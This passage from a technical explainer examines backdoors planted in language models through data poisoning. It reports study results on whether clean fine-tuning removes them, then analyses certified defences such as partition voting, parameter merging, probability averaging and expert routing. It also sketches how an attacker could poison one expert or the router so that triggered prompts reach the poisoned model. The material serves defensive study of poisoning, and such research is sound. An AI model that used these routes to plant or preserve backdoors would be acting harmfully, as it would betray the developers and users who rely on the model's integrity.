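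Evidence is mixed on whether clean fine-tuning removes such a backdoor:

- **It can survive.** Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data with documents that described the malicious command as normal practice for certain file paths. After supervised fine-tuning, a model of 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 percent of triggered prompts. After two further stages of clean training, the figure was 92.7 percent.
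- **It can fade.** *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that made models favour one name or product over another. About 40 percent of the effect remained after fine-tuning in a model of 65 million parameters, and less than 15 percent in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion.
- **Targeted training can nearly remove it.** When Souly and colleagues trained their backdoored Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly opposed the behaviour, and a real defender may not know which behaviour to oppose.

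Splitting the fine-tuning data may make a poisoned base model harder to repair, because each copy of the model is trained on only a fraction of the clean examples. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning disappeared almost completely after 100,000 clean examples. With 20 partitions, each copy would be trained on 5,000 of them.

### Merging and routing instead of voting

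Running many language models to take a vote is slow, so a developer might instead train models on separate partitions and merge them into one by averaging their parameters. DPA's proof relies on each corrupted model changing at most one vote, so it doesn't apply to the merged model. A corrupted parameter can have any value, so it can shift the average by any amount.

Suppose a parameter equals 1 in all 20 models and one poisoned example pushes it to 41 in one of them. The average becomes 3, and the merged model uses that value for every prediction. The developer could limit how far each model moves from the shared base, which would also limit the change in the average. But a small change in the parameters can still change the output, so the developer would also need a proof like the one Sosnin and colleagues use to follow every possible training run. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification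 for Natural Language Generation* lists merging among defences that are largely heuristic, meaning they come without a guarantee.

Averaging the models' predicted probabilities limits each model's influence because a probability can't exceed 1. With 20 models, corrupting one lowers the leading token's average by at most 0.05 and raises a rival's by at most 0.05. If the leading token is ahead by 0.6 and ties go to it, the attacker has to corrupt at least seven models. This bound works like DPA's certificate and requires the same isolation during training, but the developer still has to run every model.

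Routing sends each prompt or token to one or a few expert models. If a single expert decides the output, as in the earlier example of a company with a model for each product, one poisoned example in that expert's partition may be enough to change the answer. A worst-case certificate is then zero, however many other experts there are.

The router can also break the isolation between experts. If it learns from all the data, one poisoned example may change which expert handles any prompt, even if the experts train separately. An attacker could poison one expert and also poison the router so that it sends triggered prompts there. A fixed routing rule prevents the attacker from changing the route through training, but if the rule is public, the attacker knows which expert to poison.

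A routed system could keep a useful guarantee by sending each prompt to a group of experts and letting them vote. The size of the group then limits the certificate. If five experts vote, the certificate can't be larger than two, even if the system has hundreds of other experts.
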